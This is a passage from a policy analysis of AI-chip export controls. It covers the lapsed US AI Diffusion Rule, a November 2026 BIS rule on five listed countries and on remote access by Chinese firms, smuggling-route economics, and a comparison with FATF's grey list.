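BIS set the caps in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States to align its export controls and technology security.

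A cap on chip imports limits how much damage one lax country can do. If smugglers divert 40 per cent of a country's chips, a cap of 50,000 limits the loss to 20,000. This works even if no one catches the smugglers, as long as someone counts the imports.

Approved data centre operators could exceed the national cap. In *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the customs law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the aim was to give access to companies and destinations willing to accept safety and security conditions. An operator based in the top tier could place up to 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country. An operator based in the middle tier could install the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. In return, operators had to secure their buildings and networks and report on their chips.

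This gave companies an incentive to behave well even where their governments didn't insist on it, but the incentive for governments was weaker. Poland and Switzerland were in the same tier as Malaysia. Better enforcement could win a country a higher cap through an agreement with Washington, but the rule set no standard for promotion to the top tier.

Small orders were a weak point because a company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without the chips counting toward its country's cap. A smuggler with ten front companies could have bought 17,000 a year.

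Nobody knows how well these measures would have worked, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. It has two main parts, one for chips sent to risky countries and another for chips that Chinese companies rent.

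The first part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between holders within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The new rule also restores older licence requirements that covered many other countries, including Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates.

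Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the exporter reports them. American cloud companies can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. One argument for the exemption is that the United States can prosecute a company based in Seattle far more easily than one based in Johor. But the exemption doesn't depend on conduct, so a careless American operator gets easier terms than a careful Singaporean one.

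The second part applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate owners are based there. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, which would cost around $26 million at their release price. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

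BIS had previously treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The new rule narrows that exception. Its licence requirement applies to the movement of the chips and to later changes in how a data centre uses them. An operator that buys servers for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company would need a licence once it crossed the threshold.

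The threshold covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, without any of them needing a licence. The company would find it difficult to train one large model across the ten sites, but could easily run finished models there. Operators also have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which is harder where company registries are poor.

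Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports. Some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a 30-day grace period. Anyone can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster also thinks BIS makes contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers.

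A Chinese company could also buy chips for its own subsidiary abroad. BIS has required a licence for that since 2023, but some companies were apparently unsure where the requirement applied. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that it applied everywhere outside the United States.

In the November rule, BIS also cut the number of ways to overcome the presumption that advanced chips a factory makes for an unfamiliar designer need a licence. The change particularly affects designers in countries that face licence requirements themselves.

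### The American list and the grey list

Like FATF's grey list, the rule publicly names countries whose controls are supposedly too weak, but the procedure is very different.

| | FATF grey list | US rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Member governments, after a review by experts from several countries | The US government |
| Standard | 40 published Recommendations and 11 outcomes | Risk of diversion, with no published score |
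| Evidence | A public report, which the country can challenge in draft | No country-by-country account |
| Warning | Normally a year to fix the main problems | In force on publication, with comments afterwards |
| Action plan | Agreed with the country, with deadlines | None in the rule's summary |
| Way off | Complete the plan and pass a visit | No test for removal in the rule's summary |
| Direct consequence | None, though banks may cut back | Licences required by law |

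Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out the missing evidence. BIS also calls the risk in the five countries "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. These are different standards, since a country that imports many chips could have a higher risk than most even if its checks are good.

Brazil is the most puzzling choice. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the reason is a data centre project in the port of Pecém linked to TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance. If so, Brazil is on the list because of who might use its chips rather than because of smuggling, and better customs checks would not address that concern.

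The lack of a set way to get off the list matters more than the lack of an explanation. A penalty raises a country's effort only if more effort would reduce the penalty. If Singapore's companies would still need the same licences after it doubled its inspections, the listing gives it no reason to double them. The United States can reward improvement by granting licences faster or negotiating a country's removal, but then each government has to guess how much improvement would be enough.

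One penalty in the rule does depend on a country's conduct. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also blacklist the companies involved. This is a much stronger threat than any FATF can make. But Washington might not be able to tell a country that is ignoring smuggling from one that lacks inspectors.

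The American approach is at least fast. The United States published its list and put it into force within a week, while FATF can take years to move from evaluation to listing. FATF's procedure would be too slow on its own for a trade in which smugglers can change routes in weeks and the most valuable product changes every year or two.

Within weeks, Nvidia had told server makers to halt shipments while it adapted to the new rules, according to Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026). When one company sells most of the product, its caution can affect even careful buyers.

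### How the listed countries responded

Singapore cooperated while defending its reputation. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement of 16 November that the country does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The two governments then agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). The rule has no way for a country to be released from it, and Singapore may be negotiating one for itself.

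Malaysia had more at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and its response was more mixed. Its government told data centres to comply with the American rule (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It also planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington formally communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A deputy minister announced a review of past shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

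On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rule because "we don't even know who are importing these chips". AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the importers.

Malaysia's own permit rule helps explain the gap. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports American AI chips or ships them through the country to another. The rule covers only chips leaving Malaysia, so officials don't learn from it who brought chips in, and they can't easily notice if a company imported 10,000 and has only 4,000 left.

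The minister's complaint is only partly convincing. Importers fill in customs declarations, and journalists used Malaysian customs data to count Megaspeed's purchases. Malaysia could also require every importer of AI chips to register. But customs categories may not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and American suppliers know exactly what they sold. Singapore has also complained of limited help from American authorities. If the United States wants these countries to enforce its rules, sharing sales records would be an easy first step.

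The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that he would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia. He would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets. In the theory's terms, Malaysia places a low value on keeping chips from China and a high value on trading with both sides.

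Thailand's central bank expected limited harm as long as Thai businesses could meet the American requirements and explain their investments (Coglianese, 2026, *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs*). Jornal de Brasília reported on 17 November that Brazil's government was still assessing the impact (*Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). Indonesia had already promised to cooperate with the United States on export controls in a July 2025 joint statement on trade.

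These responses cover less than three weeks and consist mostly of promises. Singapore and Malaysia had also been investigating chip diversion since early 2025, so not everything they did afterwards was due to the rule. But it did lead both governments to publicly offer more than they had before.

### Asking the chip where it is

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would rely less on foreign records. As introduced, it would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location within six months of the bill becoming law. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorized location.

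One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection could delay it even if the chip is nearby.

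This would help even where customs officers are few or corrupt. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but investigators would have a reason to visit if it stopped responding. It would not address remote access, since someone in Shanghai could use a chip without moving it from its approved location in Malaysia.

### What the chipmaking countries can refuse

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each have legal powers over part of the supply chain.

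- The Netherlands can use an EU regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses, which lets a member state add its own controls for public security. Since September 2023 it has required licences for some of ASML's advanced lithography machines beyond those already on the common lists.
- Japan controls exports through its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2023 it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without naming China.
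- South Korea licenses strategic goods under its Foreign Trade Act and has a separate law to protect important industrial technology.
- Taiwan licenses what it calls strategic high-tech commodities under its own Foreign Trade Act. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list of buyers for whom exporters need a permit.

Export controls work best at a country's own border. The Dutch government can stop a lithography machine from leaving the Netherlands, and Taiwan can do the same with a server. Both governments can ask who will use the product, but they have no inspectors in Thailand to check the answer.

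American pressure has encouraged some of these controls. The United States at one point required its own licences for certain older ASML machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its controls to these machines, so ASML could apply for licences from the Dutch government instead of the American one. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. An ally could therefore keep control of its own exports by restricting them itself.

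In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The same package added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List. According to Holland & Knight, some were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore as well as China.

### When the United States sells to China

On 15 January 2026 the United States relaxed its own controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, whereas they previously presumed they would refuse them.

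The policy also raises money. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the easier review appears to be tied to importing the chips into the United States first and paying a 25 per cent tariff on them. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

This makes it harder to ask other countries for sacrifices. A Malaysian official might reasonably wonder why Malaysia should turn away a Chinese customer for H200s when Nvidia can apply to sell them to China directly and the US Treasury takes a share. The theory also implies that if legal sales halve the value of stopping each smuggled chip, every country's preferred level of effort halves too, and the level that the earlier group of three reaches on its own falls from 2 to 1.

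There are two reasons not to make too much of this. The United States still bars its best chips from China, so partners that stop those chips from reaching China are still protecting something of value. Singapore and Malaysia also both offered more cooperation in November 2026, ten months after the change. They may have cared more about access to American chips than about whether American policy was consistent, and a threat to cut off that access works whatever they think of the policy. The Dutch and Japanese governments are harder to threaten this way because the United States needs their chipmaking machines too.

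In August 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of technologies that need a licence to export. If it did the same with advanced AI models, a Malaysian data centre that wanted to run one for its Chinese developer on a large number of Nvidia chips could need permission from both Beijing and Washington.

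## How far the theory and the FATF evidence apply to compute

Stricter checks in one country help only if the chips don't reach the buyer through another. In a strict weakest-link model, the chips always get through elsewhere, so better checks anywhere except in the laxest country achieve nothing. But a real smuggling route can carry only a limited number of chips, and this limit changes which country matters most.

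### When a barred buyer can switch routes

Suppose a barred buyer wants 60,000 chips and will pay up to 40 per cent above list price. Smugglers could bring the chips through any of three countries. Each country's checks add a different amount to the price, by making smugglers pay for front companies, false paperwork and lost shipments. Smugglers can also move only a certain number of chips through each country before suppliers or police become suspicious.

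- Country A adds 10 per cent and can pass 20,000 chips.
- Country B adds 30 per cent and can pass 50,000.
- Country C adds 50 per cent and can pass 100,000.

The buyer fills the cheapest route first, so it gets 20,000 chips through A and the other 40,000 through B. It never uses C, which costs too much.

| Situation | Through A | Through B | Through C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
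| A tightens to 50% | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| B tightens to 50% | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| A and B both tighten to 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A has no capacity limit, B and C both add 50% | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |

Country A has the weakest checks, but tightening it alone stops only 10,000 chips, because half of the 20,000 that went through A move to B, which has spare capacity. Tightening B alone stops 40,000, because A is already full. On these numbers, the second-laxest country is the better place to start. Tightening both stops all 60,000, compared with a total of 50,000 from tightening each alone, so each government's action stops more chips if the other acts too.

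Smaller improvements may not stop any chips. If A's checks added 25 per cent to the price instead of 10, all 60,000 chips would still get through, and the buyer would pay more. At the H100's release price, the extra 15 per cent on 20,000 chips would cost $102 million. But real buyers differ in how much they will pay, so a price rise would deter some of them.

The last row is a strict weakest-link case. The buyer can get all 60,000 chips through A and can't afford B or C, so A alone determines whether the buyer gets all of them or none.

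The number of chips that get through is generally the smaller of what the buyer wants and the combined capacity of every route it can afford. If each affordable route could carry the whole order, the buyer would need only one, and the laxest country would set the level of control for all. If the buyer wanted 200,000 chips, it would use all of A's capacity and all of B's. Closing A would then stop 20,000 chips and closing B would stop 50,000, so the countries' efforts would add up.

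A practical way to test for the weakest-link problem is therefore to measure how much of a closed route's traffic reappears elsewhere. Compute control is a weakest-link good if all of it reappears and a summation good if none does. In the example, the figure is 50 per cent for A and zero for B. Researchers could apply this test to the American rule of November 2026 by checking whether server imports rise in the neighbours of the five countries it affects.

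The weaker-link formula fits chips only in part. When its parameter ρ is negative, Cornes and Hartley set the level of the good at zero if any country makes no effort, however small that country's weight. A country that had no checks but could pass on only 500 chips would do far less damage than that. Values of ρ between 0 and 1 fit better, because the smallest efforts still matter most but one complete failure doesn't cancel everyone else's work.

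### How easily the trade can move

The documented smuggling schemes on Epoch AI's list range from a college student with six chips to the alleged Super Micro scheme, with about 80,000 chips equivalent in computing power to 141,000 H100s. That scheme and the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres account for about nine tenths of the computing power on the list. The alleged Super Micro scheme is about a fifth of the median estimate for all smuggling, so no known scheme could have handled all the smuggling. But a country can host several schemes, so its smuggling capacity may be larger than that of any one scheme.

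Small buyers can get chips through far more countries than a developer that wants 200,000 of them. C4ADS found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of the chips in one eight-chip server. Someone who wants a single server can get it through almost any country, so controls on purchases of that size are only as effective as those of the laxest country.

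Buyers may also be willing to pay much more than 40 per cent extra. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker resold about $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent, while another resold about $50 million worth for $103 million. Part of the markup is profit, so it overstates what enforcement costs the smugglers. But if the buyer in the example would pay 60 per cent extra, tightening A and B to 50 per cent would not stop any of the chips, because C alone could supply all 60,000.

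For rented chips, the limits are more physical. A country that only passes chips on needs only a warehouse, but one that rents out 50,000 H100s needs 50 megawatts of power before cooling. Long contracts also slow switching. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Few other places have room. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined.

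These limits loosen with time. Tan cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's market for housing other companies' servers will grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. A route that is full this year may have room in three years, so a country matters more the longer it stays lax. Buyers also act before rules change. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described Chinese companies hurrying to secure foreign capacity four days before the United States released its new rule.

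### Renting as another route

A buyer that can't smuggle chips may be able to rent them, so a customs service can block smuggling without reducing the buyer's computing power. ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power smuggling and renting each provide.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
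| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, China would still have had 84 per cent of its compute without smuggled chips. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from what China's AI models need and got almost the same result. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the figure for rented chips is mostly informed guesswork.

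Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's first analyst thinks network delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. Tan's account is more plausible, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the developer's distance matters little. Developers can also avoid sending data over the network. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home.

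Renting also means that a country can be the weakest link even when it enforces its own controls. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a cloud provider in Japan, a close American ally with its own chip controls, to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The deal was legal, so Japan had not failed to enforce anything.

The United States may now be the weakest link for renting compute. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. Sales to companies operating inside the United States are not exports, so the Bureau of Industry and Security has few powers over them, and its November rule covers data centres overseas. Chinese companies have mostly preferred third countries, probably because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the United States.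 The risk of surveillance works like the added cost in country C, and companies may accept it if the routes through third countries close.

### Suppliers, ageing chips and how much leakage matters

Transit countries matter less for AI chips because there are few suppliers. If Nvidia refuses a customer, that customer can't order directly from it through any country. CNAS (2026) describes chip production as the main limit on the growth of AI compute, because new factories take years to build. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it loses little revenue by turning away a doubtful buyer. But smugglers can still lie about who the buyer is or go to a reseller, and then the checks in each country matter again.

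A lapse in enforcement is less permanent because chips age. Smuggled chips don't multiply as a disease does, and they lose value relative to newer ones. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 60,000 smuggled H100s equal only about 24,000 B200s. Buyers who want to keep up have to buy smuggled chips again with each new generation, which gives a country that was lax last year another chance to stop them.

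How much leakage governments can tolerate depends on the purpose of the controls. In the route-switching example, limiting leakage to 20,000 chips would require only B to tighten its controls, while limiting it to 5,000 would require both A and B to do so. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling can supply the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American ones. If the purpose is to preserve that gap, the controls can work despite a few lax countries.

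A ban on secret development of dangerous AI would leave much less room for evasion. Tan notes that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. If better algorithms cut the number needed for training to a few thousand, one lax country could defeat the ban.

The United States has set a tolerable amount for some chips. Its January 2026 policy, as published in the Federal Register, caps sales to China and Macau at half the quantity of the same product that goes to American customers. A smuggled H200 may therefore do no more harm than one Nvidia could have sold legally. The tolerable amount is officially zero for the newest Blackwell chips.

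China's own chip production can make the controls easier to enforce but less useful. If Chinese factories offered an equally good chip at 25 per cent above list price, the buyer in the example would stop using B, and tightening A alone would end the smuggling. But the buyer would still get all 60,000 chips' worth of computing power.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is more than double the upper end of the Institute for Progress forecast and more than the median estimate of all smuggling up to the end of 2025, but less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's expected output. About a third of Huawei's chips would use foreign memory that the company had stockpiled or smuggled, so Chinese production partly depends on the same kind of trade.

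Compute control is closest to a weaker-link good in which a few large hubs matter most. For small orders, it is almost a strict weakest-link good, because nearly any country can fill them. For the largest orders, it depends on something closer to the sum of countries' efforts, because the buyer needs every route it can find.

### FATF's conditions compared

This makes the task smaller than FATF's, because a chip regime could achieve a lot by improving controls in perhaps five or ten countries. It would still have to influence those countries, and FATF has influenced governments under conditions that chip controls only partly share. No study has isolated the effect of each condition, so the comparison relies on judgement.

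| Condition | FATF | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A shared aim | Almost every government has promised to meet the standard | Host countries want the chips and may not mind who uses them |
| A standard seen as fair | Members write it together, though powerful ones can fall short safely | The United States writes it and often changes it |
| A credible assessor | Experts from several countries publish a report | The US government publishes no country scores |
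| Visible performance | Laws are easy to see, but laundering is hidden | Officials could count chips, but few do |
| Intermediaries who react | Thousands of banks decide separately | One company dominates, with a few server makers |
| A cost to the listed country | Probably a modest fall in money received through banks | Licences at once, and possibly fewer data centres |
| No rival source of supply | The main banking centres are hard to replace | Chinese chips are weaker and scarce, but improving |

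Chips look better than banking on intermediaries, cost and, potentially, visibility. They look worse on the political conditions, which may be harder to change.

### Whose aim and whose standard

A host country with no opinion about China's military may still care strongly about its own growth. Malaysia's services sector grew 5.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, helped by demand for data centres, and construction grew 6.5 per cent, according to central bank figures cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) argued that Malaysia would probably need new legal powers over computer rental, with enforceable duties for the companies that provide it. Those duties would fall on companies whose investment the government wants.

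A country that profits from weak controls may still agree to tighten them. The Bahamas and the Cayman Islands earned money from secrecy but met FATF's demands in 2000 because they had more to lose by refusing. Checks on smuggling should be easier to accept, since a data centre that keeps its chips loses little from them. Checks on renting out computing power threaten much more of the business. If half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, as people in the industry say, the government can't turn those customers away without shrinking the industry.

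Fairness is a problem even among US partners. BIS said it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide caps partly because the rule had caused tension with trading partners it placed in a "second tier", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Park writes that officials and companies in Tokyo feared Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment would lead to retaliation from Beijing and the loss of Chinese customers. Park wants Washington to offset such losses, which would be a side payment of the kind the theory recommends.

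FATF's record shows that a standard can work without being applied fairly. The United States and Britain did badly when researchers tested whether firms there would set up anonymous companies, yet smaller countries still rush to avoid FATF's grey list. But those smaller countries had promised to meet the standard, whereas Malaysia and Brazil never agreed to keep chips from China.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a multilateral system modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which national agencies would license chips according to their power, quantity, buyer and purpose. Violators could lose access to suppliers. This would answer the complaint that one country makes all the rules, but it would leave enforcement to national agencies, so the laxest agency would still be the weak link.

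The choice of assessor matters for similar reasons. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 BIS rule, the first the fellow had seen that BIS didn't write itself. A listed government could reasonably suspect that its place on the list had more to do with trade negotiations than with its customs checks. The United States has better information than a visiting FATF team would, including intelligence and exporters' records, but it would need to share enough of it for others to believe its verdict.

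### Chips that someone could count

Chips are easier to count than laundered money because they are physical objects that a visitor can find in a rack, whereas laundered money is easily mixed with legitimate money. For example, Nvidia's records listed servers equivalent to some 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, but Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, but it gives investigators a specific discrepancy to investigate, which banking supervisors rarely have.

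Current controls make little use of this advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone verifying the end user after a sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but don't provide the means to do either. Investigators usually trace diversion after it has happened. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. According to *5G CATS* (2026), the charge is that more than $300 million worth of servers went through Malaysia and Singapore to China with false paperwork. *5G CATS* adds that in such cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

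A single inspection may not be enough. Epoch AI documents a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. The inspectors wanted to make sure that the equipment was properly installed, and the broker still completed the deal. An inspector who checks for working servers may miss a false buyer, and chips can be moved after they are counted.

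A government may not track chips even when another government asks it to. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). The minister formed a task force to tighten the rules. About 20 months later, a different trade minister told parliament that Malaysia didn't know who was importing the chips.

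Without regular counts, a country's performance against smuggling is about as hard to measure as its performance against money laundering. Epoch AI's estimate of undetected smuggling is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A country would have no reliable figure to show that it had improved.

### Who reacts, and what it costs

Market enforcement may work better for chips than for banking. Each bank decides for itself whether a grey-listed country is worth the risk, and many ignore the list, whereas a decision by Nvidia affects most of the chip market. The current shortage also helps, because a supplier with more orders than it can fill can replace a lost customer within weeks. If supply catches up with demand, refusing a customer will cost suppliers money, and they may become less careful.

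The same concentration makes the reaction less independent. Thousands of banks are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason, but one chip company can misjudge a country or lobby to have a rule changed. Cloud providers, which are more numerous, would have to check who rents the chips. Tan expects these checks to raise the providers' costs and reduce their revenue, so the providers have a reason to do the checks badly.

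For a listed country, licence requirements are a more certain penalty than losing some bank business, but the exemption for American companies makes them less severe. According to Tan, the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A listed government may therefore keep its biggest investors while local companies bear most of the burden. The exemption protects useful business, but it also weakens the pressure on the government to improve.

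### Chinese chips as an alternative

A country listed by FATF can't easily replace banks in New York and London, but a data centre that loses access to Nvidia could in principle buy from Huawei. Tan warns that heavy compliance demands could push foreign-owned data centres towards Huawei.

Few could switch to Chinese chips soon. Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export, and Chinese customers want those chips too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* says Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, based on existing orders. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

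But comparing chips by raw computing power exaggerates the gap for some buyers. A data centre that runs finished models often needs fast data transfer to and from memory more than fast arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes a second, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which moves 8. At those prices, both provide 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. The Huawei price is a guess, and Nvidia's better software would still give it an advantage, but a host country that mainly wants to run models may find Huawei's chip good enough once Huawei can supply it.

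China also has the trading relationships it would need. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, calculates that China's exports of computing products rose 43.5 per cent between 2021 and 2025, to 206.5 billion euros, with Malaysia and Vietnam among the main destinations. That total covers all kinds of computer hardware, so it is weak evidence about AI chip exports, but the companies that would sell and service the chips are often already in these markets. The United States' threat to withhold chips will probably remain strong for several years, though that period could be shorter if it uses the threat so often that buyers decide to pay for independence from American chips.

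### The case against the comparison

A sceptic could still argue that FATF is the wrong model, because it mostly targets criminals and chip controls target a great power. China can punish a country for improving its checks, which a money launderer can't do. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths when the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and American defence companies depend on them. Malaysia can hardly promise to resist Chinese pressure if the United States had to back down.

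In the theory, fear of retaliation can turn a country's benefit from the controls into a loss. Suppose the third country in the earlier group loses 1 for each unit of protection, so that b = 10, 2 and −1. It would need a payment of about 10.4 to join the other two at their best joint level, compared with 8 for an indifferent country and 3.56 for one with b = 2. A listing could also scare such a country into complying, but its government would then have every reason to do as little as it could get away with.

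The sceptic can add that FATF doesn't design its standard to hold back one country's economy. It blacklists North Korea and Iran, but both have few allies and little trade to lose, whereas China is a major customer and investor for the countries whose cooperation matters most to chip controls. On this view CoCom is the closer precedent, and it relied on allies who already feared the Soviet Union.

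These objections are strong against copying FATF's list but weaker against reviewing what countries do. CoCom's restrictions also targeted a great power, yet neutral Austria, Finland and Switzerland controlled re-exports in return for easier access to American technology. A chip regime would need similar bargains with a handful of hubs, not with every country that could re-export a few servers.

A host country also has its own reasons to stop smuggling. Singapore refuses to enforce American export controls, but it is prosecuting people for allegedly lying to server suppliers, because fraud damages its reputation as a place to do business. If a standard required only honest declarations, a register of importers and a record of where the chips went, a host country could adopt it without taking a position on China. Beijing would also find it harder to object to Malaysia knowing what is in its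 own data centres.

This common ground covers smuggling but not open renting. A country could know exactly where every chip was and still rent most of them to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies already get more than twice as much computing power from renting abroad as from smuggling. Limiting such renting would mean asking host countries to take a side.

Governments would find it much easier to agree to review one another under a treaty that China had joined, because the standard would no longer be one state's policy and China would have less reason to retaliate. But a single lax country could do more damage, because a treaty against secretly building dangerous AI could tolerate far fewer missing chips than a policy meant to slow China down.

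## What a peer review of national compute controls would need

Several proposals describe international bodies that would judge how well countries govern AI. The most detailed, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes an International AI Organization modelled on FATF and on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

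The scheme has five steps, of which the last two are optional.

1. The organization and national regulators agree on minimum standards. In one version, a country would have to license advanced AI models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. The organization certifies countries. A country passes if it has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them, which assessors would judge partly by results, as FATF does.
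3. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
4. Members also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
5. After some lead time, a country has to write these trade limits into its own law to keep its certificate.

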